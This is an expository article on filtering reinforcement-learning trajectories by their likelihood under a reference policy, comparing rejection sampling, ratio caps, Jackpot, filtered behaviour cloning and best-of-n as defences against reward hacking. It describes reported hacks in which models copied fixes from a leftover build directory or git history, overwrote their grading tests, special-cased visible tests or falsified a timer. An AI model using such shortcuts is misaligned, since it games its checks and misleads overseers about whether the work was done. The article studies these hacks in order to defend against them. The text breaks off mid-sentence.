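# Likelihood-based filtering of reinforcement learning trajectories using a reference policy

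## Policies, likelihoods and reward hacks: what the filter works on

Likelihood-based filtering is a way to choose which of a model's attempts at a task to train it on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. A likelihood filter also checks how probable each attempt is under another model, called the reference policy. The training code then discards attempts that are too improbable or gives them less weight. If the score has a flaw, some attempts will score well only because of it, and the hope is that these are improbable enough under the reference policy for the filter to catch them. However, good new ideas are also improbable, so the filter may remove attempts that use them.

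### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. A policy is any rule that gives the probability of each next action, and here the policy is the language model. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last token. For a mathematics question, it includes the reasoning and the answer. For a coding agent, it also includes every command the agent ran and the computer's replies.

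Training runs in a loop, for which the standard account is that of Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject. The current policy, written π, produces several trajectories for a prompt. A reward model (a second network that predicts human preferences) or an automatic check scores each one. The training code converts each score into an advantage, A, which measures how much better the trajectory did than the average, and then moves the parameters θ a small step:

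change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(trajectory)

The gradient term ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes this trajectory more probable. The size of the advantage scales the step, and its sign determines whether the step makes the trajectory more or less probable. The loop then repeats with new samples from the slightly changed policy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reasoning tasks, computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and two pass with a score of 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success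 more strongly than a common one, which is desirable when the success is a real discovery. In its usual form, GRPO also gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so whatever the model did on the way to a passing score becomes more probable.

### Where the score and the task part ways

The true reward is how well a trajectory does what the designers intended. Nobody has a formula for that, so training uses a score called the proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists familiar proxies such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code. In coding and mathematics, the proxy usually comes from a verifier, an automatic check that passes or fails a response. A reward hack is a trajectory that has a high proxy reward but does not do what the designers intended. Benign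 exploration is the sampling of unusual trajectories that do what the designers intended.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across a mixture of tasks, documents several hacks from coding work. In one training environment, the model had to implement missing functionality but instead copied a finished implementation from a leftover build directory. On a task from the benchmark SWE-bench that involved repairing the web framework Django, the model ran "git show", which displays recorded changes to a project, to retrieve the official fix from the history. It applied the fix, and the tests passed in the ordinary way. The developers then deleted the revealing history, the build artifacts and the duplicate source directories, and isolated the test files so that an agent could not alter its own grading.

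A copied fix may be identical to the correct one, so the fault lies in how the model got it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes this kind of hack from the ordinary false positive, in which a wrong patch passes incomplete tests. A verifier that inspects only the final state of the code cannot detect copying, but a likelihood filter at least works on the whole trajectory, including the command that fetched the answer.

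The obvious remedy is a better verifier, but building one is difficult. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined an automated way of adding tests to block known exploits, and found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models failed on the correct reference patch. Such tests would penalize correct solutions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares three other remedies in an environment where a small model, Qwen3-4B, can overwrite the tests that grade it. Two of them penalize hacks detected by an imperfect monitor. A likelihood filter is attractive because it needs only a second set of probabilities, not a perfect verifier or a hack detector.

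The hack share is the fraction of verifier-passing probability that belongs to reward hacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call this quantity the "hacked share" in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They split the responses that pass into correct ones, with total probability p_G, and hacks, with total probability p_H. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the expected reward is p_G + p_H and the hack share is p_H / (p_G + p_H). A policy that passes 60% of the time using only correct responses therefore has the same expected reward as one that passes 60% of the time using only hacks.

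Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the verifier on 99.4% of test prompts but gave the correct answer on only 2.2%. The initial training had included demonstrations of the hack, which made this result more likely, but reward hacking can also be frequent without them. Rogero cites a June 2026 analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in which an auditor model reviewed 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Rates vary widely between models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in tests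 by the security startup Gray Swan over 25 scenarios, reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### The probability of a trajectory

Since a language model gives each token a probability in light of everything before it, the probability of a whole response is a product:

π(response) = π(token 1) × π(token 2 | token 1) × π(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

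A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09, the product of the three. This product shrinks fast as responses get longer. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the same response has a log probability of 1,000 × ln 0.9, or about −105, which a computer can store without trouble.

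A response of 100 tokens, each with the same probability of 0.9, has a log probability of about −10.5. Its raw probability is much lower than the short response's, even though each token is just as likely. A filter with a fixed cutoff on raw probability will therefore discard long trajectories because of their length, and an honest repair can easily take more steps than a copied one.

One remedy is to compare two policies on the same trajectory using the probability ratio, which is the trajectory's probability under one policy divided by its probability under the other. The ratio is most often π / π_ref, where π_ref is the reference policy. According to Lambert, the reference is usually the model from the previous training stage. The ratio can also be calculated for agents, even though the full probability of an agent's trajectory includes the chance that the computer returns each particular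 reply, which no one can calculate. Those chances are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the model's own tokens.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses the comparison of two policies into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the probability ratio, over samples from the first policy. Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.5 each. The ratios are 0.56 and 5, and the divergence is

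KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The order of the policies matters. Sampling from the reference and averaging ln(π_ref/π) gives 0.368 nats instead, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to sum over, so practitioners estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring the same tokens under both models, and averaging the difference in log probability. Lambert describes this method in *Lecture 10* of a course built on the textbook.

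KL divergence is an average over responses, so it can stay small even when the ratio for one response is large. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.0001, and training raises it to 0.01 and scales down all other probabilities to make room. The ratio for that response is 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats because the response still appears in only about one in a hundred samples. A limit on KL divergence can therefore allow large ratios for rare responses that a limit on each trajectory's ratio would rule out.

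### Filtering by reward, by likelihood, or by both

Filtering by reward alone keeps every trajectory that scores well, however strange, including reward hacks. If the filter uses only likelihood, it keeps the trajectories that the reference policy would plausibly have produced, good or bad, and these are mostly failures when the reference policy mostly fails at the task. The useful methods combine reward and likelihood. Some do so explicitly, for instance by requiring a trajectory to pass the verifier and have a minimum probability under the reference policy, or by subtracting a penalty for improbability from the reward. Others use likelihood implicitly by sampling every candidate from the reference policy, so trajectories it rarely produces are rarely available to select.

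A hard rule makes a yes-or-no decision about a trajectory or token, while a soft rule changes its weight by degrees.

| Method | What is compared with what | Hard or soft | Invented for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Probability under a target policy with probability under the sampling policy | Hard, with a random element | Drawing samples from a distribution that is difficult to sample directly |
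| Filtered behavior cloning | Each sample's score with a threshold | Hard | Simple, efficient learning from successful attempts |
| Best-of-n | The scores of n samples with one another | Hard | Better answers without further training |
| Quantilizers | An action's score with the top fraction of what the reference would do | Hard | Limiting the harm from a badly specified goal |
| KL penalty | Current policy with a frozen reference, on average | Soft | Preventing drift and over-optimization of the reward |
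| Trust region | Current policy with the policy that generated the batch | Hard or soft, depending on the version | Stable updates and reuse of samples |
| Token and sequence masks | Current policy with the rollout policy | Hard | Mismatch between the training and sampling software |

As the last column shows, only quantilizers were originally designed mainly to deal with a flawed goal, though this was one of several concerns behind the KL penalty. The other methods were designed to make training stable or to waste fewer samples. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known trust-region method for language models, stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion since the batch was sampled. This limit applies equally to a token in a valid proof and a token in a command that deletes the tests. Any protection the other methods give against reward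 hacking is therefore a side effect and needs separate evidence.

Recent practice has moved further toward stability. Lambert observes that the KL penalty is disappearing from 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, with GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without one, and that attention has shifted to drift from the rollout policy, the copy of the model that generated the samples. He also argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That may be right for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but it is harder to believe for an agent that can search a file system and a project history, given what *Maco-RL* found in its training runs.

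### Five responses to one prompt

A small invented example lets us compare the methods on the same numbers. The prompt asks for code, and the reference policy can respond in five ways.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Log probability | Verifier | What was intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct solution | 0.10 | −2.30 | Pass | Yes |
| Novel correct solution | 0.001 | −6.91 | Pass | Yes |
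| Common shortcut hack | 0.02 | −3.91 | Pass | No |
| Rare exploit | 0.0001 | −9.21 | Pass | No |
| Failures | 0.8789 | −0.13 | Fail | No |

The four passing responses have a total probability of 0.1211. The two hacks account for 0.0201 of that, so the hack share is 16.6% before training begins. Nearly all of it comes from the common shortcut, which might be code that special-cases the visible tests. The rare exploit might be a command that overwrites those tests. Common and rare hacks both occur in real training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes some exploits that models found by chance and then amplified once rewarded, and others that earned reward from the beginning.

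For simplicity, each class counts as a single response. In practice, "ordinary correct solution" covers an enormous number of different programs, each with a tiny probability, and a filter that evaluates one trajectory at a time can use only that tiny probability.

With a probability of 0.0001 per sample, the rare exploit has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 8,000 samples (1,000 groups of eight). The novel solution is almost certain to appear. If either one is the only pass in its group, it gets the advantage of 2.65 computed earlier. Training then makes the policy slightly more likely to produce it again in the next batch.

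The current policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so every ratio π / π_ref initially equals 1 and a filter on that ratio has nothing to reject. A floor on π_ref can reject responses starting with the first batch. With these numbers, a floor of 0.0005 would keep the novel solution and discard the exploit, but only because the exploit is ten times rarer in this example. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same floor would keep the exploit and discard the novel solution. The reference policy almost never gives either response, and both pass the verifier, so it is unclear whether a rule based on likelihood can identify the wanted one.

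## Rejection sampling: accepting a trajectory by its probability ratio

Rejection sampling turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by randomly discarding some of them. Cowan (2025), in *Monte Carlo Techniques*, credits it to John von Neumann. In likelihood filtering, the samples are trajectories from the current policy π, and the aim is for the kept trajectories to resemble those the reference policy π_ref would have produced.

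Papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, which selects responses by reward and doesn't compute a probability ratio. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes how developers generate several responses, score them with a reward model and fine-tune the language model on the best ones.

### Exact rejection

The classical algorithm has two steps:

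1. Draw a trajectory x from π.
2. Accept x with probability π_ref(x) / (M π(x)). Otherwise discard it and draw again.

M is a constant at least as large as the highest value of π_ref/π for any trajectory, which keeps the acceptance probability from exceeding 1. The proof that this works takes two lines:

P(draw x and accept it) = π(x) × π_ref(x) / (M π(x)) = π_ref(x) / M

P(accept any trajectory) = Σ π_ref(x) / M = 1/M

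Dividing the first line by the second gives π_ref(x), so the accepted trajectories are exact samples from the reference policy. The filter accepts a fraction 1/M of the trajectories. M must be finite, so π must be able to produce every trajectory that π_ref can. Wang (2026), in *Computer Intensive Statistics*, gives an example with two bell-shaped curves. Rejection can turn samples from a Cauchy distribution, which has many extreme values, into samples from a normal distribution, which has few, but it cannot do the reverse because no finite M is large enough.

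The earlier example of five responses to a coding prompt can show what exact rejection does to a trained model. We assume here that training has changed their probabilities as follows.

| Response | π_ref | π after training | Ratio π/π_ref | Accepted by exact rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct solution | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 9.5% |
| Novel correct solution | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.57% |
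| Common shortcut hack | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Rare exploit | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.014% |
| Failures | 0.8789 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 100% |

The model now passes the verifier on 75% of attempts, but 53% of those passes are hacks (0.40 of 0.75). Failures have the highest π_ref/π, at 0.8789/0.25, so M is 3.52 and the filter accepts 28% of the attempts. Only 12.1% of the accepted attempts pass, the same as before training, and hacks are back to 16.6% of passes. The novel solution is also back to one accepted attempt in a thousand. Perfect rejection toward the reference removes everything the model has learned, good and bad, and the developers could have gotten an equivalent batch by sampling from the reference directly.

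Rejection sampling also needs more attempts as the model improves. If training cut the failure rate to 0.001, M would rise to 879, and the filter would have to examine 879 attempts on average to accept one.

### Capping the ratio

A softer rule leaves modest changes alone and thins out only the trajectories that training has raised a long way above the reference. It accepts x with probability

min(1, C × π_ref(x) / π(x))

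where C is a constant that the developers choose. Any trajectory with a ratio π/π_ref of C or less always survives. To find the distribution of the kept samples, multiply by the probability of drawing x in the first place:

π(x) × min(1, C π_ref(x) / π(x)) = min(π(x), C π_ref(x))

The sum of this quantity over all trajectories is Z, the fraction of samples that the filter keeps. Dividing by Z gives the distribution of the kept samples, where no trajectory has more than C/Z times its reference probability. Once a trajectory reaches C times its reference probability, further training does not increase how often it is sampled and kept. Setting C to 1/M gives exact rejection sampling again, and setting C above every ratio keeps all samples.

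Among rules that keep the same fraction of samples, this one also brings the kept distribution closest to π_ref. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* for image generators, where they wanted the most realistic output for a limited number of discarded samples. To derive it for KL divergence, let a(x) be the acceptance probability and fix the fraction of samples kept. Minimizing the divergence from π_ref to the kept distribution then means maximizing Σ π_ref(x) ln a(x). Raising a(x) increases this sum at a rate of π_ref(x)/a(x) and increases the kept fraction at a rate of π(x). At the optimum, the ratio of these two rates must be equal for all trajectories with a(x) below 1, which makes a(x) proportional to π_ref(x)/π(x). Where that would exceed 1, the filter always accepts the trajectory.

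Verine and colleagues proved that, for a given number of discarded samples, the same rule brings the distribution of accepted samples closest to the reference under every f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between distributions that includes KL divergence in both directions. Getting closer to the reference also preserves any hacks the reference policy uses.

They also proved that any filter of this kind that keeps at least a fraction 1/K of the samples cannot multiply the probability of any trajectory by more than K. This is because rejection increases a trajectory's share of the batch only by removing others. A filter that keeps three quarters of a batch can therefore make a rare good solution at most a third more common.

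The cap applies to the filtered batch, and the training method determines whether it also applies to the policy. A model trained to imitate the batch will roughly reproduce the capped distribution. In policy-gradient training, each exploit trajectory that passes the filter still has a positive advantage, so it makes the exploit more probable. The filter slows this increase but may not stop it.

### What the cap does to the five responses

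With C = 10, the filter accepts all the failures, all the ordinary solutions (ratio 3) and all the common hacks (ratio 10). It keeps 20% of the novel solutions (10/50) and 0.5% of the rare exploits (10/2,000). The remaining probability in the passing classes is 0.30 for ordinary solutions, 0.01 for novel solutions, 0.20 for common hacks and 0.001 for rare exploits, a total of 0.511. Common hacks and rare exploits together account for 0.201 of this, so the hack share falls from 53% to 39%.

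The filter has almost eliminated the rare exploit but has not touched the common shortcut, which now makes up nearly all of the hacking that remains. It has also discarded four out of five novel solutions. Other values of C give different trade-offs:

| C | All samples kept | Novel solutions kept | Common hacks kept | Rare exploits kept | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% | 10% | 0.05% | 16.6% |
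| 3 | 61% | 6% | 30% | 0.15% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 76% | 20% | 100% | 0.5% | 39.3% |
| 50 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53.3% |

A stricter filter does not always give a lower hack share. Loosening C from 10 to 50 lowers it, because the filter recovers all the novel solutions and lets in only a few more exploits. At C = 3 and below, the cap binds on every passing response, so they all return to their reference proportions and the hack share stays at the reference's 16.6%. In this example, C = 3 looks like a good choice if novelty does not matter, and C = 50 if it does. But choosing C this way requires knowing which responses are hacks, and developers who knew that could remove the hacks directly.

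As with a floor on π_ref, the novel solution does better than the exploit only because it started out more probable. If the reference instead gave both a probability of 0.0001, the filter with C = 10 would keep 2% of the novel solutions and 0.5% of the exploits. The percentages differ because training has raised the exploit's probability further, but the kept trajectories of each kind make up the same fraction of all samples, C × π_ref = 0.001. The hack share would be 40%.

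### Rejecting or weighting

Importance weighting keeps every sample and corrects for the wrong sampling distribution by weighting each one by w = π_ref/π. A response therefore counts for less if the current policy produces it too often, and for more if too rarely. Wang shows that the weighted average is unbiased. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

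For estimating an average, weighting makes better use of the same samples. Suppose we want the reference policy's pass rate, 12.1%, from 1,000 attempts by the trained policy in the example. Exact rejection keeps about 284 of them, and the resulting estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. This advantage is general for large samples. If h is the quantity to average and μ its true mean, the variance per draw is

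weighting: E[w² (h − μ)²]

rejection: M × E[w (h − μ)²]

with both averages over samples from π. No weight exceeds M, so the first expression can never be larger than the second.

When the two policies are far apart, a few samples get huge weights, and the variance can be huge even though the estimate is unbiased, according to lecture slides from UBC. If training had cut the failure rate to 0.001, each failure would get a weight of 879, and a single one in a batch could dominate the update. Exact rejection never counts a sample more than once, but it wouldn't help the developers here because it would discard almost the whole batch. Truncated importance sampling prevents huge weights by capping them at a constant, which introduces some bias.

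The capped rule also has a weighted version. Instead of keeping a trajectory with probability 0.2, the training code can always keep it and multiply its contribution by 0.2. The average update is the same, but individual updates vary less, which matters for rare discoveries. If a batch contains five novel solutions, the random filter with C = 10 discards all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), whereas the weighted version always includes a small contribution from each. Rejection saves the computation of gradients for discarded trajectories, but not the computation already used to generate them.

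### Long trajectories

Small changes in the per-token ratio compound over the thousands of tokens in a real trajectory. Suppose training has made each token of a 1,000-token solution just 1% more probable than under the reference. The ratio for the whole solution is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With C = 10, the filter would keep such a solution about once in 2,100 attempts. It would keep the rare exploit, which has a ratio of 2,000, about ten times as often.

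Raising C does not solve this, because a cap of 21,000 would accept both the long solution and the exploit every time. The long solution is not unusual, since the KL divergence from the reference usually grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence reaches 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a typical trajectory of that length from the trained policy has a ratio in the tens of thousands. Cowan notes that rejection sampling can be too inefficient to be practical in high dimensions, and each token a language model generates adds a dimension.

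An alternative is to apply the cap to each token separately, so that a token that is 1% more probable passes. But many small increases can produce a hack as well as a harmless change of style. If the exploit's 2,000-fold increase is spread evenly over 20 tokens, each is 1.46 times more probable, and a cap of 10 per token rejects none of them. If the increase comes entirely from one decision, such as the first token of a command that overwrites the tests, the filter will almost certainly reject that token. Whether it also removes the rest of the exploit depends on how the training code handles the remaining tokens.

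### Jackpot: a budget for each token

*Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a token-level version of the capped rule for a purpose unrelated to reward hacking. Generating attempts often accounts for 80% of the cost of reinforcement learning, so they wanted a small model to generate the attempts that a larger model learns from. The two models disagree about many tokens, and training collapses if the small model's attempts are used without correction. Exact rejection sampling is impractical even for a single token. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries, and if the large model assigns one rare token a far higher probability than the small model does, M becomes enormous and the filter rejects almost everything.

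Jackpot works as follows:

1. The small model writes the attempts, and the software records the probability it gave each token.
2. The large model computes its own probability for the same token. The training code keeps the token with probability min(1, p_large / (λ p_small)), where λ plays the part of 1/C.
3. The code masks each rejected token, so that it contributes nothing to the update. The rest of the trajectory stays in place, and the small model does not write a replacement.
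4. The code reweights the kept tokens to correct for the difference that remains between their distribution and the large model's.

The small model also trains on the task and learns to imitate the large one, which keeps the gap between them from widening. With the default λ = 1, the filter keeps a token half the time if its probability is 0.2 under the small model and 0.1 under the large one, and it rejects nothing if the two models' distributions are identical. Developers can adjust λ to reach any acceptance rate they choose. In simulations with λ near 1, the filter kept more than 90% of tokens and reduced the KL divergence between the two distributions, sometimes by a factor of ten.

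Reweighting requires Z, the acceptance rate at each position, and computing it exactly requires storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues instead estimate Z by summing over the 20 most probable tokens from each model and rescaling the result to match the observed acceptance rate. This adds less than 3% to the computation. The optimality guarantee applies only to one token at a time. The text before each token still comes from the small model, so the whole trajectory does not follow the large model's distribution.

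The large model serves as the reference here, but it is also the model being trained. Once it has learned a hack, the hack's tokens are probable under it and pass the filter. If the small model samples an exploit that is improbable under the large model, Jackpot will mask some of its tokens, but it will do the same to a correct solution that is improbable under the large model. In both cases, the unmasked tokens keep the advantage computed for the whole trajectory. Using the rule against hacking would require replacing the large model with a frozen reference. Chen and colleagues did not test this or measure reward hacking, and all their experiments used mathematics problems.

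Jackpot performed well as a correction for mismatched models. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the attempts used to train an 8-billion-parameter one, the larger model reached 82.7% on the MATH-500 benchmark with Jackpot, compared with 76.5% with truncated importance sampling and an added term to keep the models close. It reached 79.5% when it generated its own attempts. Another experiment trained a single 4-billion-parameter model with up to 128 updates on each batch of its own attempts, so the later updates used stale data. Jackpot scored 80.0%, compared with 60.2% for ordinary training with PPO's clipping and 19.1% for truncated importance sampling without clipping.

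Both parts of Jackpot, masking and reweighting, matter when the data are stale. With masking alone, the model peaked at 78.8% on MATH-500 before training collapsed, compared with 83.8% with both. Jackpot adds little when the mismatch is small. In a test where the sampling software stored some numbers at lower precision, Jackpot scored 81.3% and truncated importance sampling scored 83.7%.

Jackpot delays collapse in the two-model setting, but training could still diverge after about 300 updates. Collapse came much sooner when the small model stayed fixed. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used attempts written by a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter model to train a 3-billion-parameter one. With Jackpot, accuracy on competition problems peaked at 33.9% after 40 updates and fell to 13.4% after 70. With truncated importance sampling, it had reached zero after 60.

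## Keeping the best of what the reference produces: filtered behavior cloning, best-of-n and quantilizers

Rejection sampling filters the current policy's trajectories, while another family of methods samples from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring trajectories. A trajectory that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 attempts will usually be missing from a batch of 100, so it can't be selected. This protection against rare trajectories weakens as developers draw more samples or repeat the procedure.

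### Filtered behavior cloning

Behavior cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded behavior. Filtered behavior cloning discards the low-scoring recordings first:

1. Sample trajectories from the reference policy, or take them from an existing log.
2. Score each trajectory.
3. Keep those above a threshold, such as all that pass the verifier or the top 10%.
4. Train the policy to maximize the total log probability of the trajectories kept.

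The method comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try new actions. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) lists results for simulated robots that learned from the log of another agent's training run. A hopping robot scored 18.1 when it imitated the whole log and 75.9 when it imitated only the top 10% of trajectories. For a walking robot, the scores were 26.0 and 62.5. The best offline algorithms in the comparison reached 95.0 and 81.8, so the simple filter achieved most of their improvement over imitating the whole log. But filtering discards data. On a simulated kitchen task, a policy scored 62.5 when it learned from all the demonstrations and 28.9 when it learned from only the top 5%.

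The best-known version for language models is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as repeating the same steps, with the newly trained model generating the responses for the next round. Some versions keep only the highest-ranked response for each prompt, as *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes.

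With a pass-or-fail verifier, one round divides the probability of every passing response by the reference policy's pass rate, provided the model learns to reproduce the kept responses perfectly. In the example of five responses to a coding prompt, the pass rate was 0.1211, so each passing response becomes 8.26 times as probable. The ordinary solution rises from 10% to 82.6%, the novel solution from 0.1% to 0.83%, the common shortcut from 2% to 16.5%, and the rare exploit from 0.01% to 0.083%. The hack share is still 16.6%. A second round changes nothing because every response now passes.

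In this idealized case, then, filtered behavior cloning leaves the share of hacks among the successes unchanged. It also gives novel solutions the same weight as any other success, whereas GRPO would give a lone success in a group of eight an unusually large advantage.

### Why imitating successes approximates reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg, building on older work in robotics, show that filtered behavior cloning maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The objective J is the expected reward of the policy π, which one can rewrite as an average over samples from the reference policy:

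J = Σ π(x) R(x) = Σ π_ref(x) × [π(x)/π_ref(x)] × R(x)

For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + ln z, with equality only at z = 1. Applying this to the ratio in brackets gives

J ≥ Σ π_ref(x) R(x) ln π(x) + constant

where the constant does not depend on π. If R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the sum includes only the passing trajectories, and maximizing it is the same as training on the filtered data.

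The bound is exact when π equals π_ref and gets looser as they move apart. In the coding example, the perfectly trained policy always passes, so J is 1. But every passing response has a ratio of 8.26, so the bound guarantees only 0.1211 × (1 + ln 8.26), or 0.38.

A looser bound can lead to a worse policy. Qin and Springenberg give the example of two levers, where pulling the left one succeeds half the time and pulling the right one always succeeds. A reference policy that picks at random produces twice as many successes with the right lever as with the left. A policy trained on those successes therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and succeeds on 5/6 of its attempts. Always pulling the right lever would be better, but the filter discarded the failures, which were the evidence against the left lever.

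To fix this, Qin and Springenberg weight each kept trajectory by π_lag/π_ref, where π_lag is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. The inequality then applies to π/π_lag, which stays close to 1, so the bound stays tight. In the lever example, trajectories with the right lever gain weight as the policy comes to prefer it, and the policy ends up pulling it every time. They clip or smooth the weights to keep a few trajectories from dominating.

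A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with this weighting on 1,000 curated reasoning examples scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. The gain on MATH-500 was 0.4 points. The weights were approximate, because a Gemini model had written the examples and its token probabilities were unavailable.

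This weighting increases a trajectory's weight when π/π_ref is high, whereas the capped acceptance rule reduces it. If the kept trajectories include a reward hack that the policy has begun to favor, the reweighting will speed up the policy's shift toward it. Tightening the bound brings training closer to full reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, including its flaws.

### What the failures add

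Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with methods that also learn from failures. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per round and four responses to each prompt. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
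| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only on prompts with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ corrects for how the policy changes during training on a batch, and clips large probability ratios as PPO does. With these additions, training on successes alone came within a percentage point of GRPO. Without the clipping, the correction did worse than plain RAFT.

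RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, which fell much faster under RAFT++ and left the model with fewer new approaches to try. A looser upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved later results. Training on failed responses seems to help mainly by preserving this variety, but it can also do harm. Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method, improved most when the training code skipped prompts where every response was wrong. GRPO skips these prompts automatically, because identical scores give every response an advantage of zero.

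None of these experiments measured reward hacking. Negative examples would not directly discourage it, because a successful hack counts as a positive example. But the loss of variety from training only on successes could matter. If most early successes on a task are hacks, the model may stop trying honest approaches before it gets good at them.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Developers often use it without any training, but they can also train a model on the selected responses.

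Best-of-n makes any response x at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The response can only be selected if it appears among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n × π_ref(x).

The KL divergence takes slightly more work. Let u be a response's rank by score, as a fraction between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) of what the reference produces. If there are no ties, samples from the reference have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such ranks has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the probability ratio at that rank. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so

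KL = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ties can only make the divergence smaller, so this formula is an upper bound. For n = 16, it gives 1.84 nats, and the highest possible ratio is 16. For n = 1,000, it gives only 5.91 nats, but the ratio can reach 1,000.

Suppose the rare exploit in the coding example scores higher than everything else, perhaps because the score also measures speed and the exploit falsifies the timer. The reference produces it with probability 0.0001. Best-of-n then returns it 0.16% of the time for n = 16, 9.5% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 10,000. If the verifier only passed or failed responses and we chose randomly among the passes, the hack share would stay at 16.6% for any n.

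### When best-of-n starts to hack

The damage usually appears only beyond some value of n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many responses is often one that the proxy overrates. They proved that as n increases, the average true reward can only keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last pattern reward hacking, and its peak the hacking threshold.

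A simple invented case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true reward equals the rank u, except that the top 1% of responses by proxy score are hacks with a true reward of zero. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.81 for n = 9 or 10, and falls to 0.36 by n = 100, which is worse than not selecting. If hacks occupy the top fraction α, the peak is near n = 1/√α, so if hacks are 100 times rarer, the best n is about 10 times larger.

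Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved a more general bound. Let ε be roughly the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random reference responses is better. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most

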